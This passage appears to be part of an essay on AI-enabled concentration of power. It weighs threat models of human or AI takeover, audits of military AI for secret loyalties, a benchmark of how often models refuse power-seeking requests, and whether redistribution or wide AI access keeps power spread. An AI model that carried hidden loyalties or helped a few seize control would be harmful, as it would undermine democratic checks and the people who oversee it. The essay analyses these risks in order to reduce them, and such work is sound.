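An engineer can check a military AI system for hidden loyalties, and a parliament can require the army to use two suppliers, without either having a view on what power is. Threat models, which set out step by step how a harm might come about, can describe machines surrounding the parliament building so that members can't get in, without using the word "power". Hadshar writes in her notes that insisting on the distinction between human and AI takeover, or between deliberate and emergent concentration, is often unhelpful. In the interview she adds that researchers are still fairly confused about the subject and should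 not settle on one threat model too soon.

This is right about individual scenarios and about those two distinctions. Whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems counts as "human" seldom affects whether a scenario could happen. But the distinction between power-to and power-over does affect whether one step of an argument supports the next. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that every step on the way to a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. Someone who describes each step without the word "power" has already met that requirement. The problem arises when someone writes in a summary that AI "gives the few power" and readers supply whichever sense they like.

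We also need to say whose power we mean when comparing remedies. Hadshar points out that auditing models for secret loyalties might prevent a company from staging a coup but might also weaken companies as a check on the government. For instance, an audit could expose a hidden way for a company to deactivate its systems if a president misused them. Whether the audit reduces the danger depends on how it changes the company's power over the government and the government's power over everyone else.

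Some experimental evidence suggests that the distinctions pick out real differences. In the PowerBench tests, Martorell and colleagues considered whether a request to take power from someone just combines a request to gain power with a request that someone else lose it. If so, models might be expected to refuse it about as often as the other two put together. They refused it 6 percentage points more often than that, though the margin of error is wide, from about 1 to 11 points. A test that treated all requests about power alike could not have found this difference, but the result shows how models respond rather than what is harmful.

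So a threat model doesn't need a general definition of power, as long as each step specifies who could do what and against whose resistance.

### Would redistribution or wide access keep power spread?

If AI produces enormous wealth, governments could tax it and share it out. Hadshar expects some redistribution by default but doubts that rich countries would share much with poor ones. Her interviewer makes a good case for optimism, pointing out that retired and unemployed people keep the vote today even though they can't strike.

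Norway is the most encouraging example, because it became rich from oil and remained democratic. Hadshar suggests that either Norway already had strong institutions, or it never depended on oil enough for them to weaken. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If strong institutions protected Norway, today's democracies may survive automation too, but if low dependence did, a state that gets nearly all its revenue from AI will be in more danger than Norway ever was. Norway alone is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. The example of pensioners doesn't settle the question either, since they live among workers who still have leverage and who expect to retire themselves.

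Even generous payments restore only power-to. A citizen with a large income can do a great deal, but the third premise of the repaired argument is still true of her if the government can stop the payments at will and doesn't need her for anything. Sharing control would be better. If every citizen had an equal vote in running the firm, they could together replace its managers, and the few would no longer control the AI systems. This would block the argument at step 2 rather than compensate people for its conclusion. It would work only as long as somebody enforced those votes when the managers resisted.

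Wide access to AI looks more promising than payments, because it gives people tools as well as money. It would directly reduce the danger that Davidson and his co-authors see in exclusive access. Hadshar would give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best systems, and hopes AI will make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate.

Even if everyone has access to the same model, those with more money can use more of it. Suppose anyone can rent an agent for $1,000 a year. A citizen with $1,000 to spend gets one, and a company with $1 billion to spend gets a million. Companies can hire people too, but Hadshar notes that workers are slow to train, hard to coordinate and sometimes unwilling, whereas a company can buy more copies of an AI system almost at once. Opening the same model to everyone could therefore increase the advantage of those who already have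 more money. Stead and Hobbs describe a related possibility, in which a developer makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

The outcome would depend on what people used their agents for. A thousand journalists with one good agent each could not outproduce the company, but they might not need to. If they published evidence of a secret loyalty in drones meant for the army before the drones entered service, the government could still refuse to buy them. The same evidence would be much less useful once the army depended on the drones.
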